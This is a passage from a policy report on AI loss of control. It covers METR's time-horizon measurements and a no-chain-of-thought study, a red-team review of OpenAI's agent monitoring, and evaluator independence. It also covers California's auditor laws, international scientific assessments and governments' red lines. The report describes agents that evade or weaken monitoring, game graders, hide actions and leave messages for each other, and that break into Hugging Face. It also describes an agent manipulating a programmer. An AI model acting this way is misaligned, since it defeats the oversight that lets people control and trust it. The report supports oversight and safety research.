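METR is best known for the "time horizon", which measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete by how long they take a human. This matters for loss of control because an agent that can do a week's work, instead of needing a person again after a few minutes' work, may do a lot before anyone checks it.

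METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the horizon as the task length, measured by how long human experts take, at which an agent should succeed with a given reliability, such as 50% or 80%. To calculate it, METR times people doing the tasks. It then runs each model about eight times on each task and fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*.

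Suppose an agent completes 80% of the tasks that take an expert one hour and 50% of those that take an expert four hours. Its 80% horizon is one hour and its 50% horizon is four hours. These times describe how difficult the tasks are, so the agent itself might finish a four-hour task in ten minutes.

METR published its latest measurement on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would grow about tenfold in a year.

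This is faster than some METR staff expected. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls guessing in January that the best model would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours.

METR's estimates for the best models are very uncertain. Cotra reports that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a plausible range of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few very long tasks, and for many of them it could only guess how long a person would need. The November update added longer tasks, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warns that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

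The update also included tasks that call for judgment, on which models did much worse. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that forecasts based on the time horizon greatly exaggerate what AI can do in practice. At 80% reliability, Naam's METR-style estimates are 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI found in its internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam derived those estimates from a broader index of benchmark scores, so the comparison is stronger evidence against extrapolating METR's trend than against METR's measurements.

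Both criticisms are good reasons not to assume that an agent with a one-week horizon can replace an employee for a week. They are less reassuring about loss of control. Breaking into a server is more like METR's checkable tasks than like philosophy because the agent can tell whether it got in, so an agent with poor judgment could still be very good at it.

OpenAI and Google now calculate time horizons from their own internal work, and the British institute reports hacking ability by the length of the task. METR (2026) in turn used Inspect, the institute's open-source testing software, to re-estimate the horizons of 14 models in January. But California and the EU still decide which developers to regulate mainly by how much computation they use in training, so a longer time horizon doesn't by itself trigger any duty under their laws.

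### What can a model plan without writing it down?

Deception is harder to measure than ability, because a model that deceives well leaves little evidence. Developers rely heavily on reading a model's chain of thought, which works best if the model can't carry out a complicated plan without writing down its reasoning.

*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested models on 43 benchmarks from different fields without letting them write out their reasoning, and scored them by METR's 50% time-horizon measure. It builds on work by Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher who helped METR investigate the July attack. GPT-5.5 could answer questions that take a person roughly three minutes. The time horizon for models answering without written reasoning has doubled about once a year since 2019.

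A working week is about 800 times as long as three minutes. The ratio is only a rough guide because the two figures come from different models and tasks, but it suggests that models still depend heavily on written reasoning for long projects. If both trends continue, the gap will widen, which would help anyone who monitors chains of thought.

But three minutes of silent thought may be enough for a model to decide to lie about a log file or leave something out of a report. A model can also write down an innocent excuse for what it is doing, as Mythos 5 did in the British tests. The study measures an ability that hidden scheming would require, but doesn't show that GPT-5.5 has ever schemed. The newer GPT-6 Astra may be able to do more in silent thought.

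Apollo Research has studied deceptive tendencies more directly, in joint research with OpenAI summarised in Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They found that a model's awareness of being tested or overseen affects its behaviour. They also found that as reinforcement learning goes on, models can increasingly favour what a grader rewards over what the user asked for, or over what OpenAI's leaders say they want. That fits the July attack, in which most of the agents aimed to learn how to fool a grader.

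### Testing OpenAI's monitoring

David Rein of METR and Adam Kaufman of Redwood Research spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the system OpenAI used to monitor its own agents. They began on 21 July, the day OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) says they had access to OpenAI's codebase, its internal documents and the instructions given to the monitors. They also interviewed about a dozen of its researchers and engineers.

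METR wanted to know how much of its agents' activity OpenAI monitored, and whether an agent could in principle disable or get around the monitoring. For models at GPT-5.5's level or above, METR estimated that the monitoring could cover only about 75% to 94% of what agents did inside the company, according to Reuters' *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* (2026).

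By studying the system, the two researchers also found several new vulnerabilities that could have let agents avoid or switch off the monitoring. The published account includes no claim that any agent used them. But they are harder to dismiss as theoretical because OpenAI had disclosed two days earlier, on 20 October, that agents had weakened its monitoring.

OpenAI received a 61-page internal report and has since said that it patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards. METR has not checked this claim. By 29 October, OpenAI had described a system with four automated layers before an alert reaches a person. The first uses probes of the model's internal activity, and a later one uses an AI agent to investigate.

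It is hard to say how much of this improvement came from the review. OpenAI was already changing its monitoring while Rein and Kaufman were there, and they assessed only the system as it stood on 21 July. The breach would also have given OpenAI plenty of reason to act. The patches are easier to credit to the reviewers, because they reported those vulnerabilities to OpenAI. This is one of the clearest examples of outsiders improving a company's working safeguard against loss of control, though the only evidence of the improvement is OpenAI's own account.

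Rein had done a similar exercise alone at Anthropic earlier in the year. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* explains that the task was to think like an "evil Claude" trying to secretly start a rogue deployment, meaning agents that run inside the company without its permission. In March, METR (2026) reported several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic had already patched. None severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. This is modestly reassuring, but the exercise covered only a subset of Anthropic's systems.

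### On whose terms?

Companies are now letting evaluators stay longer. In November, Apollo announced that six of its staff would work inside OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to subvert their own alignment and control mechanisms or those of their successors. They will look for this behaviour in training, tests and everyday internal use, and check whether anyone reading the model's reasoning could detect it. Apollo may publicly explain the limits on its work.

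Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives much fuller terms for a shorter visit. For six weeks from early December, Transluce staff will examine how well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and similar behaviour. They will see chains of thought, transcripts, safety documents and at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally.

OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. It can ask Transluce to redact non-public information from the final report. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI provides the computing power, equipment and desks.

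In return, Transluce keeps editorial control. It will list what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and it can say whether redactions seriously affected its conclusions. It will also document its working conditions according to a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, so outsiders wrote at least some of the rules for this visit.

The most important restriction is that Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models. METR attributed most of the agents in the July attack to such a model. If Transluce found the same tendencies in another one, it couldn't tell the public. The full report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, an independent oversight committee. The committee could press the company to act, but it is part of OpenAI's own governance.

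Anthropic set stricter conditions for a review of its August Risk Report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the company could veto publication or redact any part of their work. It did neither, and they changed none of their conclusions during the publication process. But they saw only the company's internal version of the report, and they call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic has since announced new arrangements for independent evaluators, and METR expects different terms next time.

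These groups are funded differently from ordinary auditors. METR is a nonprofit that accepts donations, and it took no fee for the Hugging Face investigation, though OpenAI gave it free use of a model. Apollo also promotes its own monitoring tool, Watcher, so it could benefit if companies conclude that their agents need more monitoring. This is a possible conflict of interest, though it doesn't make Apollo's research wrong.

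### Can an invited evaluator be independent?

The objection is that evaluators can't act as inspectors if they need the company's invitation. The company chooses whom to invite, what they see and sometimes what they may publish. An evaluator that embarrasses the company may not be asked back, and its staff know this when they decide how strongly to word a finding.

People also move between evaluators, companies and governments. Singer and colleagues' Carnegie report on SB 53 lists 18 writers and advisers, of whom one has since joined Anthropic, one OpenAI, and one the California office that receives incident reports. Some of this movement is unavoidable because few people understand these systems well, but evaluators may go easy on a company they could later work for.

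The published record suggests that evaluators invited in by AI developers are willing to criticize them. METR's account of the July attack was embarrassing for OpenAI, and its monitoring review exposed weaknesses in one of OpenAI's main safeguards. METR also found it plausible that Anthropic had crossed its automated-research threshold before the company said so. In November, Newsroom America reported, a heavily redacted METR study concluded that AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic. Anthropic declared the threshold met that month, though nobody has shown that METR's work persuaded it.

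The published record may be incomplete, because a company could veto a review without the public ever learning that the review existed. There is no sign that this has happened, but the critical reports that were published don't rule it out. It therefore matters that METR discloses a company's veto power even when the company doesn't use it.

The companies' control over what evaluators examine is therefore a bigger problem than the evaluators' honesty. METR's agreement on the Hugging Face attack excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards. The monitoring review covered some of what was excluded, but only up to 21 July. Each piece of work is credible within its scope, but none covers whether the repairs worked.

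Evaluators can do some of their work without an invitation from the developer. METR measures time horizons for public models, and outside researchers traced OpenAI's agents on the German wiki. Neither approach helps much with an unreleased model, unless its agents leave traces on outside websites.

### California's new rules for auditors

California has started to regulate evaluators. On 9 September 2026, Governor Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up official recognition for expert verifiers, and AB 1405, which creates a public register of AI auditors.

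SB 813 creates a designation for "independent verification organisations". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described them as "super-auditors", able to judge whether a model goes beyond the legal minimum. The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how they can apply, what they must prove and when they should lose the designation. A person, company, nonprofit or academic institution can apply.

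The agency must consider whether an applicant has enough technical expertise and is independent of the companies it assesses. A designated organisation may charge those companies the market rate, but may not accept a fee that depends on the result. After at least a year, it must start sending the agency and the legislature annual reports on its methods, governance and any funding changes that affect its independence.

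These rules would deal with some of the worries about invited evaluators, particularly over money. They don't address access, because under the law no developer has to hire a verifier or undergo an audit. Failing to meet one of the law's standards doesn't by itself make anyone liable. A developer might still want an audit because a court can consider it as evidence in a lawsuit over harm from the developer's model, although the audit doesn't settle the case.

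An early version of the bill offered a much bigger reward. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the law would have presumed that a developer with a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless an injured person showed otherwise. Legislators were right to drop this presumption, because the people testing these models still disagree about how to measure them, and a certificate might have protected a developer whose agents later escaped.

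The same early version required certifiers to address specific risks, including model autonomy and "exfiltration", the copying of a model to outside systems. The final law refers only to "risks". Whether the new verifiers ever examine loss of control will therefore depend heavily on the agency's criteria. The agency must convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, so developers will also have a say.

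AB 1405 takes effect later but is stricter with auditors. According to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the agency must open the register by 1 January 2029, and from that date nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered AI audit without registering. Auditors must avoid conflicts of interest and give the audited company a signed statement that they followed the rules. They may not retaliate against their employees for whistleblowing. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the agency can investigate, remove auditors from the register and refer cases to the attorney general.

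Legislators also weakened this bill before passing it. Earlier versions barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final law bars them from seeking or accepting one only while they are taking part in the audit. An auditor could therefore start negotiating for a job within days of giving the company a favourable report, which seems a poor rule for such a small field.

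It is unclear whether METR would have to register before repeating its monitoring review. SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that assesses internal controls "necessary for compliance with state law". Rein and Kaufman were looking for technical weaknesses, so their work probably wouldn't count. But SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, so a review might count if the developer's framework promises the monitoring being reviewed. California should settle this well before 2029, because a rule meant to keep out bad auditors could otherwise discourage researchers from repeating some of the most useful outside work so far.

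MLex (2026) describes the two laws as a first step in building the infrastructure for future audit requirements. This order is sensible because a requirement to hire an auditor would achieve little if anyone could claim to be one, but it is slow for a field in which the time horizon METR measures doubles every few months. Newsom has ordered agencies to fast-track both laws, according to Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), but the announcement gives no earlier deadlines. It also recommends making independent testing compulsory.

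## Do international scientific assessments protect anyone?

International panels of scientists read what companies, evaluators, government institutes and academics have published, and tell governments what they conclude from it. Unlike evaluators such as METR, which get to look inside a company, the panels don't test or inspect anything. Governments have backed three such efforts that deal with loss of control: the International AI Safety Report, the Singapore Consensus and a scientific panel at the United Nations.

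### The International AI Safety Report

In November 2023 the British government held a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, and the countries that attended asked for a shared review of the science, which Yoshua Bengio chairs. For the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD each nominated one person to an advisory panel. More than 100 experts contributed, and they had full discretion over the content. Outside reviewers included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The companies could point out mistakes but were not obliged to supply missing information.

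An interim version of the International AI Safety Report came out in May 2024, followed by full editions in January 2025 and February 2026. Because AI was changing too fast for a yearly report, two short "key updates" came out between the full editions, on capabilities in October 2025 and on technical safeguards in November.

The experts began with very little evidence about loss of control. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) called the likelihood of extreme failures "highly contentious". Some researchers doubted that much progress had been made towards the kind of AI system that others feared. So few studies had assessed the risk that the experts surveyed opinion instead, though they warned that this could not replace research.

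The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defined loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". A system would need abilities such as deceiving people, hacking and copying itself to reach that point. The experts broadly agreed that no existing system was capable enough, but disagreed about how likely future systems were to be. They also noted that loss of control need not be catastrophic. Computer viruses, for example, have long spread almost irreversibly without bringing down the internet, and researchers had described only in general terms how loss of control could lead to disaster.

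A year later the experts again judged that existing systems lacked the necessary abilities, though they were improving at some, such as working on their own. Models also distinguished tests from real use more often, which makes tests less reliable. When a moderator asked what had changed between the two editions, Bengio pointed to the rapid rise of autonomous agents, according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level* (2026).

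In July, five months after that edition, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. This didn't strictly contradict the experts, because they reserve the term "loss of control" for cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, and Hugging Face locked the agents out within about two days. But a minister who had read only that existing AI was not capable of loss of control would have been badly prepared for the break-in.

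### A list of research in Singapore

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) grew out of a conference that year. The participants agreed on what researchers should study, but not on how great the danger is. The paper quotes the International AI Safety Report on the lack of expert agreement about loss of control, and treats that disagreement as a reason to develop better ways of assessing the risk.

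They recommend that researchers measure both whether an AI system can undermine its developers' control and how often and why it does so against their wishes. The British institute's study of why Mythos 5 kept attacking is a good example of the second.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* came out in July 2026. It still has a section on assessing the risk of loss of control, and another on secure infrastructure for testing AI. The testing section was well chosen, since both OpenAI and the British institute lost track of agents that month in badly secured tests. But the Consensus provides no funding and doesn't assign the work to anyone. Institutes and companies were already paying for much of this research, so it is hard to show that the Consensus changed what anyone studied.

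### The UN's scientific panel

In 2024 a group of UN advisers proposed a scientific panel on AI modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), according to The Star's *AI development cannot be left to market whim, UN experts warn* (2024). The IPCC's reports are the standard reference on the climate. The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The following February it appointed the panel's 40 members by a vote of 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026).

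The Panel's members come from every region of the world and serve for three years. Two are from the United States and two from China. Bengio and the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa co-chair the Panel. Each member has promised not to take instructions from any government, and UN officials provide support but don't review or approve the findings. The Panel may not study military AI, and its reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", meaning that the Panel can describe governments' options but can't tell them which to choose.

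In its first report, published on 1 July 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) concluded that reliable ways to keep control of highly autonomous AI were lacking. It found no scientific guarantee that agents would follow instructions, and growing evidence that some already didn't. The Panel also warned that models might recognise tests and mislead the testers, and that agents working together might collude.

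When the Panel's assessment came out, OpenAI's agents were leaving messages for one another on a software server. Ten days later, they attacked Hugging Face. The assessment described much of what was about to go wrong, but too generally for anyone to act on. Only OpenAI could have known about the messages, and the Panel had no right to ask the company about them.

Some of the report's advice on human oversight is more practical than its warnings. The Panel observes that putting a person at the end of a process, or even at every step, doesn't automatically improve the outcome. It wants oversight to be measurable, with clear expectations about when a person must intervene, whether an action can be reversed and who is accountable. OpenAI had a human in the loop when the alert of 27 June came in, but no rule required that person to stop anything.

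### The brief on the July attack

The Panel can also publish short briefs between its annual reports, and it used the first to examine the Hugging Face attack. It released the brief on 21 September, two months after OpenAI admitted its part. This is fast for an international body and shows that assessments needn't take a year.

In the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio explains that researchers had long expected loss of control to require three things: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. In July all three were present in a real system. A developer can reduce the risk by working on any of them, but some are harder to fix than others. OpenAI could replace an insecure server in a day, but it is much harder to find out which parts of a model's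 training taught it to look for the flaw.

The Panel offers two interpretations of the attack. The simpler is that OpenAI neglected basic cybersecurity. The more worrying is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. If so, safeguards designed today may fail once agents understand them well enough to plan around them.

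METR's investigation supports the claims about rule-breaking and concealment more strongly than the claim that AI systems have their own goals, because most of the attackers were trying to fool a grader. The Panel doesn't predict severe loss of control or estimate its probability, but it does not treat that uncertainty as evidence that AI will remain controllable.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI had no evidence of its own. Its brief drew on disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face, METR's investigation and wider research, according to *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the page that introduces the brief. The brief therefore has the same gaps as those sources. For example, METR had agreed not to examine the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, and the Panel's 40 eminent scientists couldn't fill that gap by reading METR's account.

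International assessments could compare cases. The Panel notes that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to spot every pattern. For example, agents left messages for one another both at OpenAI and in the British institute's tests, and OpenAI couldn't have learned about the institute's case from its own records.

### Who has used the assessments?

The clearest users of these assessments are other assessments. The Singapore Consensus quotes the International AI Safety Report, and the UN Panel's July report cites the 2026 edition for some of its most important points. One is that assurance about safety depends largely on developers' goodwill. Another is the "evidence dilemma", in which governments that wait for good evidence may get it too late to act. These are good points, but the two reports are not independent sources for them, particularly since Bengio leads one body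 and co-chairs the other.

Their influence on law is harder to find. The EU's Code of Practice covers loss of control, and Bengio was one of the experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter. He and the other drafters may well have carried ideas over between the Report and the Code, but the Code doesn't use the Report's definition of loss of control. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), which applies methods from safety engineering to AI, compares the two definitions. The Code's definition, unlike the Report's, doesn't require the loss to be lasting.

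California's SB 53 uses the term "loss of control" without defining it. Stix and colleagues trace the term to an earlier report by the state's own expert working group. This shows a scientific assessment influencing a law, but the assessment was Californian rather than international.

The British government doesn't seem to have adopted the definition either, although it hosted the summit that led to the Report. The new edition, which defines loss of control, came out in February 2026, and the minister who gave parliament no definition was answering a question from that month. Singapore's digital minister and the director of the British institute discussed the Report in public the same month. This is evidence that senior officials pay attention to the Report, but it doesn't show that they changed anything because of it.

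The UN brief also didn't cause the political response to the attack. Before it appeared, the European Commission had threatened to recall models and California had enacted its two laws on auditors. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, given two days after the brief came out, Bengio accused the companies of offering no convincing technical solutions to the catastrophic risks they admit their products pose. The speech brought the issue to the UN's most powerful body but didn't bind its members.

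### Three years of defining one term

Shared definitions ought to be one of the main benefits of an international assessment. If one government counts an escaped agent as loss of control and another doesn't, they can't compare incidents or agree on a reporting rule.

So far the assessments have added new definitions of loss of control. The 2025 edition's definition requires that there be no clear path to regaining control, while the 2026 edition's also covers cases where regaining control is possible but extremely costly. In its September brief, the UN Panel uses the term whenever people can't dependably steer, limit or halt an AI system that acts on its own. This is close to the EU's wording, and it would arguably cover the attack on Hugging Face, which the Report's stricter definitions exclude. Bengio had a leading role in all four texts. Chin and colleagues would widen the idea further,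 arguing that people can lose control if AI causes enough disruption, even if no AI system gains control.

The UN's definition is better for a law on reporting incidents. Under the 2026 edition's definition, a government would hear about almost nothing until it was too late, whereas the UN's would produce many reports of small incidents.

Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, makes a different complaint about definitions, arguing that the UN Panel defines AI without mentioning the people who develop and train it, and that policies based on the report will repeat this omission. Salvaggio acknowledges that elsewhere in the report the Panel does blame design and deployment decisions for harm. But the complaint matters for loss of control because any rule about it has to identify who lost control and who must restore it.

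### Is an assessment a safeguard?

International scientific assessments protect people only if somebody uses them. They produce knowledge, the first of the six jobs a safeguard can do, and they can help others set standards. People outside the AI developers write these assessments, and no developer is required to follow them.

International assessments also depend heavily on what developers choose to reveal. In its July report, the UN Panel explains that although the law requires some disclosures, government experts mostly see the test data that companies decide to share. The panel's own account of how well Anthropic's Mythos model finds security flaws relies partly on Anthropic's announcement. Reviewers can notice inconsistencies or omissions in a company's claims, but they can't order it to hand over the missing results.

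For a country with no AI institute, an assessment may still be the best source available. The Panel cites a UN estimate that 118 countries, mostly poorer ones, take no part in the main discussions about governing AI. Officials there can't test a model or read 1,300 transcripts, so without an assessment they would have to rely on AI companies and the governments that host them. The Panel publishes its summary in all six official UN languages. An assessment might help a health ministry decide not to give an AI agent access to patient records, though it won't stop an agent from escaping.

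The United States is among the countries that could do most with the Panel's findings. American institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, compared with 35 from China and 13 from the rest of the world, according to Stanford University figures that the Panel cites. But the United States voted against appointing the Panel's members, so its government is unlikely to use the assessment to protect people.

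The Panel is barred from making recommendations, so it reviewed how aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity handle dangerous failures but left governments to decide whether to copy them. This makes the brief less useful to an official who has to decide what to do. The reason for the ban is political. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries, argues that such bodies need both scientific credibility and political legitimacy, and that they lose authority when the two are out of balance. A panel that told the United States and China how to regulate their companies might soon lose the support of both.

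The German, Japanese and Spanish governments and the philanthropic Omidyar Network Fund helped pay for the Panel's work. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the Panel has close ties to donors who financed the AI companies it assessed. The Panel's brief was critical of OpenAI, so there is no obvious sign that the money softened its findings. The Panel should still explain publicly how it handles such conflicts, because it has no legal powers and relies mostly on its credibility.

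Governments approve the main summaries of the IPCC, the UN's climate panel, line by line. This is slow and gives them a chance to weaken the wording, but they then find it hard to disown the result. The UN's AI Panel skips this step, so it can publish within weeks and avoid that pressure to weaken its wording, but no government has endorsed what it writes.

Climate scientists also get much of their data from public weather stations and satellites, so an oil company can't withhold the temperature record. The AI panels can't gain similar access by changing their procedures, because a few companies hold the most important data on loss of control. Governments now receive some of it. The EU's AI Office gets reports of serious incidents, and California gets summaries of the risks from internal models. If those authorities passed anonymised versions to the UN Panel before its next annual report,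 due for a meeting in New York in May 2027, the Panel could assess evidence that the companies had not chosen to publish.

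## Have governments drawn any red lines?

Governments, unlike the UN Panel, can decide what AI developers may not do. A red line is a behaviour or use of AI that they rule out in advance, whatever its benefits. By early December 2026, the EU had banned several uses of AI, and dozens of governments had declared that AI must stay under human control. But no government appears to have made an enforceable ban on AI systems escaping control.

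### What a red line needs

A red line for AI needs four parts: a precise behaviour, a way to detect it, an authority that decides whether someone has crossed the line, and a consequence for crossing it. A speed limit works much better than a sign that only reads "drive responsibly" because it has all four: the limit is a number, a camera can measure a driver's speed, a court can rule on the evidence, and the fine is large enough to matter.

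The capability thresholds in companies' safety frameworks don't meet this test, because the company that sets the threshold also decides whether its model has reached it.

### Nuclear weapons and military AI

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement is fairly precise, since it would rule out a computer launching missiles by itself, but it doesn't clearly rule out a system that warns a president of an attack with five minutes left to respond. A president with no other information might do what the system advised.

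The other three parts are missing, as neither country agreed to inspections, a body to judge breaches, or a penalty for them. Satellite images can show how many missile silos a country has, but they can't show what software a command centre runs.

The two presidents were also limiting how governments use AI, not how AI systems behave when nobody is directing them. Their statement still has some bearing on loss of control, because an escaped AI system can do far less damage if it can't launch a nuclear weapon.

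Xi and President Donald Trump went further in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, at least by the American account. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. The Chinese account in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi as saying that the two countries should make sure AI always remains under human control, but mentions no military commitment.

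Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the agreement would work. It isn't clear whether a cyberattack on a power grid is a "major" action, or whether a general who approves a plan in the morning is still "involved" when AI-controlled drones choose their targets that night.

The US and China have made more practical progress on warning each other. After a summit in Washington in September, they announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, as ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) reported. The dialogue was also meant to let them share testing methods, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The official announcements quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On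 AI* (2026) are nearly identical, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence".

The U.S.-China channel could help with detection, but it is not a red line because it doesn't prohibit anything. If an American model copied itself onto a server in China, officials in Washington would have someone to contact. As of mid-November, the governments had not said publicly who would respond or what would happen next (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)).

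### From Seoul to Paris

Governments came closest to naming the right behaviours at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Companies promised there to publish safety frameworks, and ministers from 27 countries and the EU issued a separate statement. The ministers recognised that severe risks could come from a model's ability or tendency to evade human oversight, for example by getting round safeguards, manipulating and deceiving people, or replicating without human approval. The United States signed, but China did not.

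This was a good list, and agents did several of these things in 2026. But the ministers only described the risks and did not forbid anything. They promised to work on thresholds at which the risks would become severe, and to make proposals before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Governments did not agree on any such thresholds at that summit.

The July attack on Hugging Face revived the idea. In September 2026, leaders including those of Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya and Singapore called for AI to remain under "human direction, oversight and control" (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). They want companies to test models before deployment and UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

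Such an institution could provide detection and an authority, two of the missing parts. But the leaders named no threshold, and convening states is a weak consequence if they then disagree. Neither the American nor the Chinese president was among the original signatories.

In Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), dated 9 November, nine governments and nine companies listed loss of control among the risks that a common evaluation framework should cover. They also agreed on the value of sharing timely information about serious "AI control incidents". The governments included Britain, France, Japan and Canada. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not Google, Meta or xAI.

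The developers' most specific promise is to build mechanisms to shut down models "within their control, including during training and internal use". It goes further than many laws by covering internal use. But the developers did not agree on when they must use the mechanisms. OpenAI already had the ability to stop its agents in June 2026 but didn't. The promise also doesn't cover the worst case, in which a model has copied itself to someone else's computers, because that model is no longer within its developer's control.

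The signatories promised to comply with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. The declaration itself contains no prohibition or penalty, but it could eventually support a prohibition if those authorities write strict standards.

### The EU's list of bans

The EU has shown that governments can draw enforceable red lines when they agree on what to forbid. Article 5 of the AI Act bans certain practices altogether, whatever safeguards a company adds. The original list has eight:

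- harmful manipulation or deception
- exploiting people's age, disability or poverty
- social scoring
- predicting whether someone will commit a crime from their profile or personality alone
- building facial recognition databases by scraping photographs indiscriminately
- inferring emotions at work or school
- using biometric data to infer traits such as race or religion
- live facial recognition by police in public places, with exceptions.

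These bans have applied since February 2025. National authorities enforce them, and a company that breaks one can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The 7% limit is more than twice the percentage limit for breaking the Act's rules on the most advanced models.

None of the eight bans is about loss of control. The ban on manipulation comes closest. It covers AI systems that use purposefully deceptive techniques to distort a person's decisions in a way that causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm, even if the distortion is an effect of the system and not its objective.

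If an agent sold in Europe invented several identities and persuaded a programmer to approve malicious code, as Mythos 5 tried to do during the British tests, a regulator could argue that the agent's provider had broken this ban. But an agent that switched off its developer's monitoring or copied itself without talking to anybody would not have manipulated anyone. Legislators drew up the list to protect people from companies and public authorities that use AI against them, so it is poorly suited to AI systems that act against their own users.

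The EU addresses loss of control through its systemic-risk duties. Companies can be penalized for breaching these duties, but each company sets its own red line.

### What China has written down

Chinese officials have described loss of control at least as plainly as Western officials have. In the first AI Safety Governance Framework, published in 2024, China's national cybersecurity standards committee warned that AI might acquire resources, copy itself and try to seize control from humans. Version 2.0, published in September 2025, adds preventing loss of control to the framework's guiding principles and recommends ways for people to intervene and stop a system in an emergency.

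The framework is guidance that lists risks for companies and regulators to consider, and a developer doesn't break the law by ignoring it. It would fail the test even if it defined every behaviour precisely, because it sets no consequences.

China's binding rules mostly address issues other than loss of control. Its 2023 measures on generative AI require companies to control what their services produce and, in some cases, to undergo a security assessment. The measures exclude AI that a company develops or uses without offering it to the public in mainland China, so they wouldn't cover an experimental agent like those in the July attack. A revised Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, commits the state to improving its monitoring and assessment of AI risks, but that provision doesn't prohibit developers from doing anything specific.

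Chinese regulators have wide discretion over technology companies and may not need a specific ban to intervene, so a Chinese developer that let an agent operate uncontrolled could still face consequences. But with discretion alone, developers don't know beforehand where the line is, and other countries have no commitment to hold China to.

### What scientists and campaigners proposed

Scientists have been more willing to write actual lines. In March 2024, Chinese and Western researchers met in Beijing under the International Dialogues on AI Safety, or IDAIS, and agreed on five. Two concern weapons development and serious cyberattacks. The other three are directly about loss of control:

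- **Replication and improvement.** No AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance.
- **Power-seeking.** No AI system should act to increase its power and influence unduly.
- **Deception.** No AI system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross the other lines.

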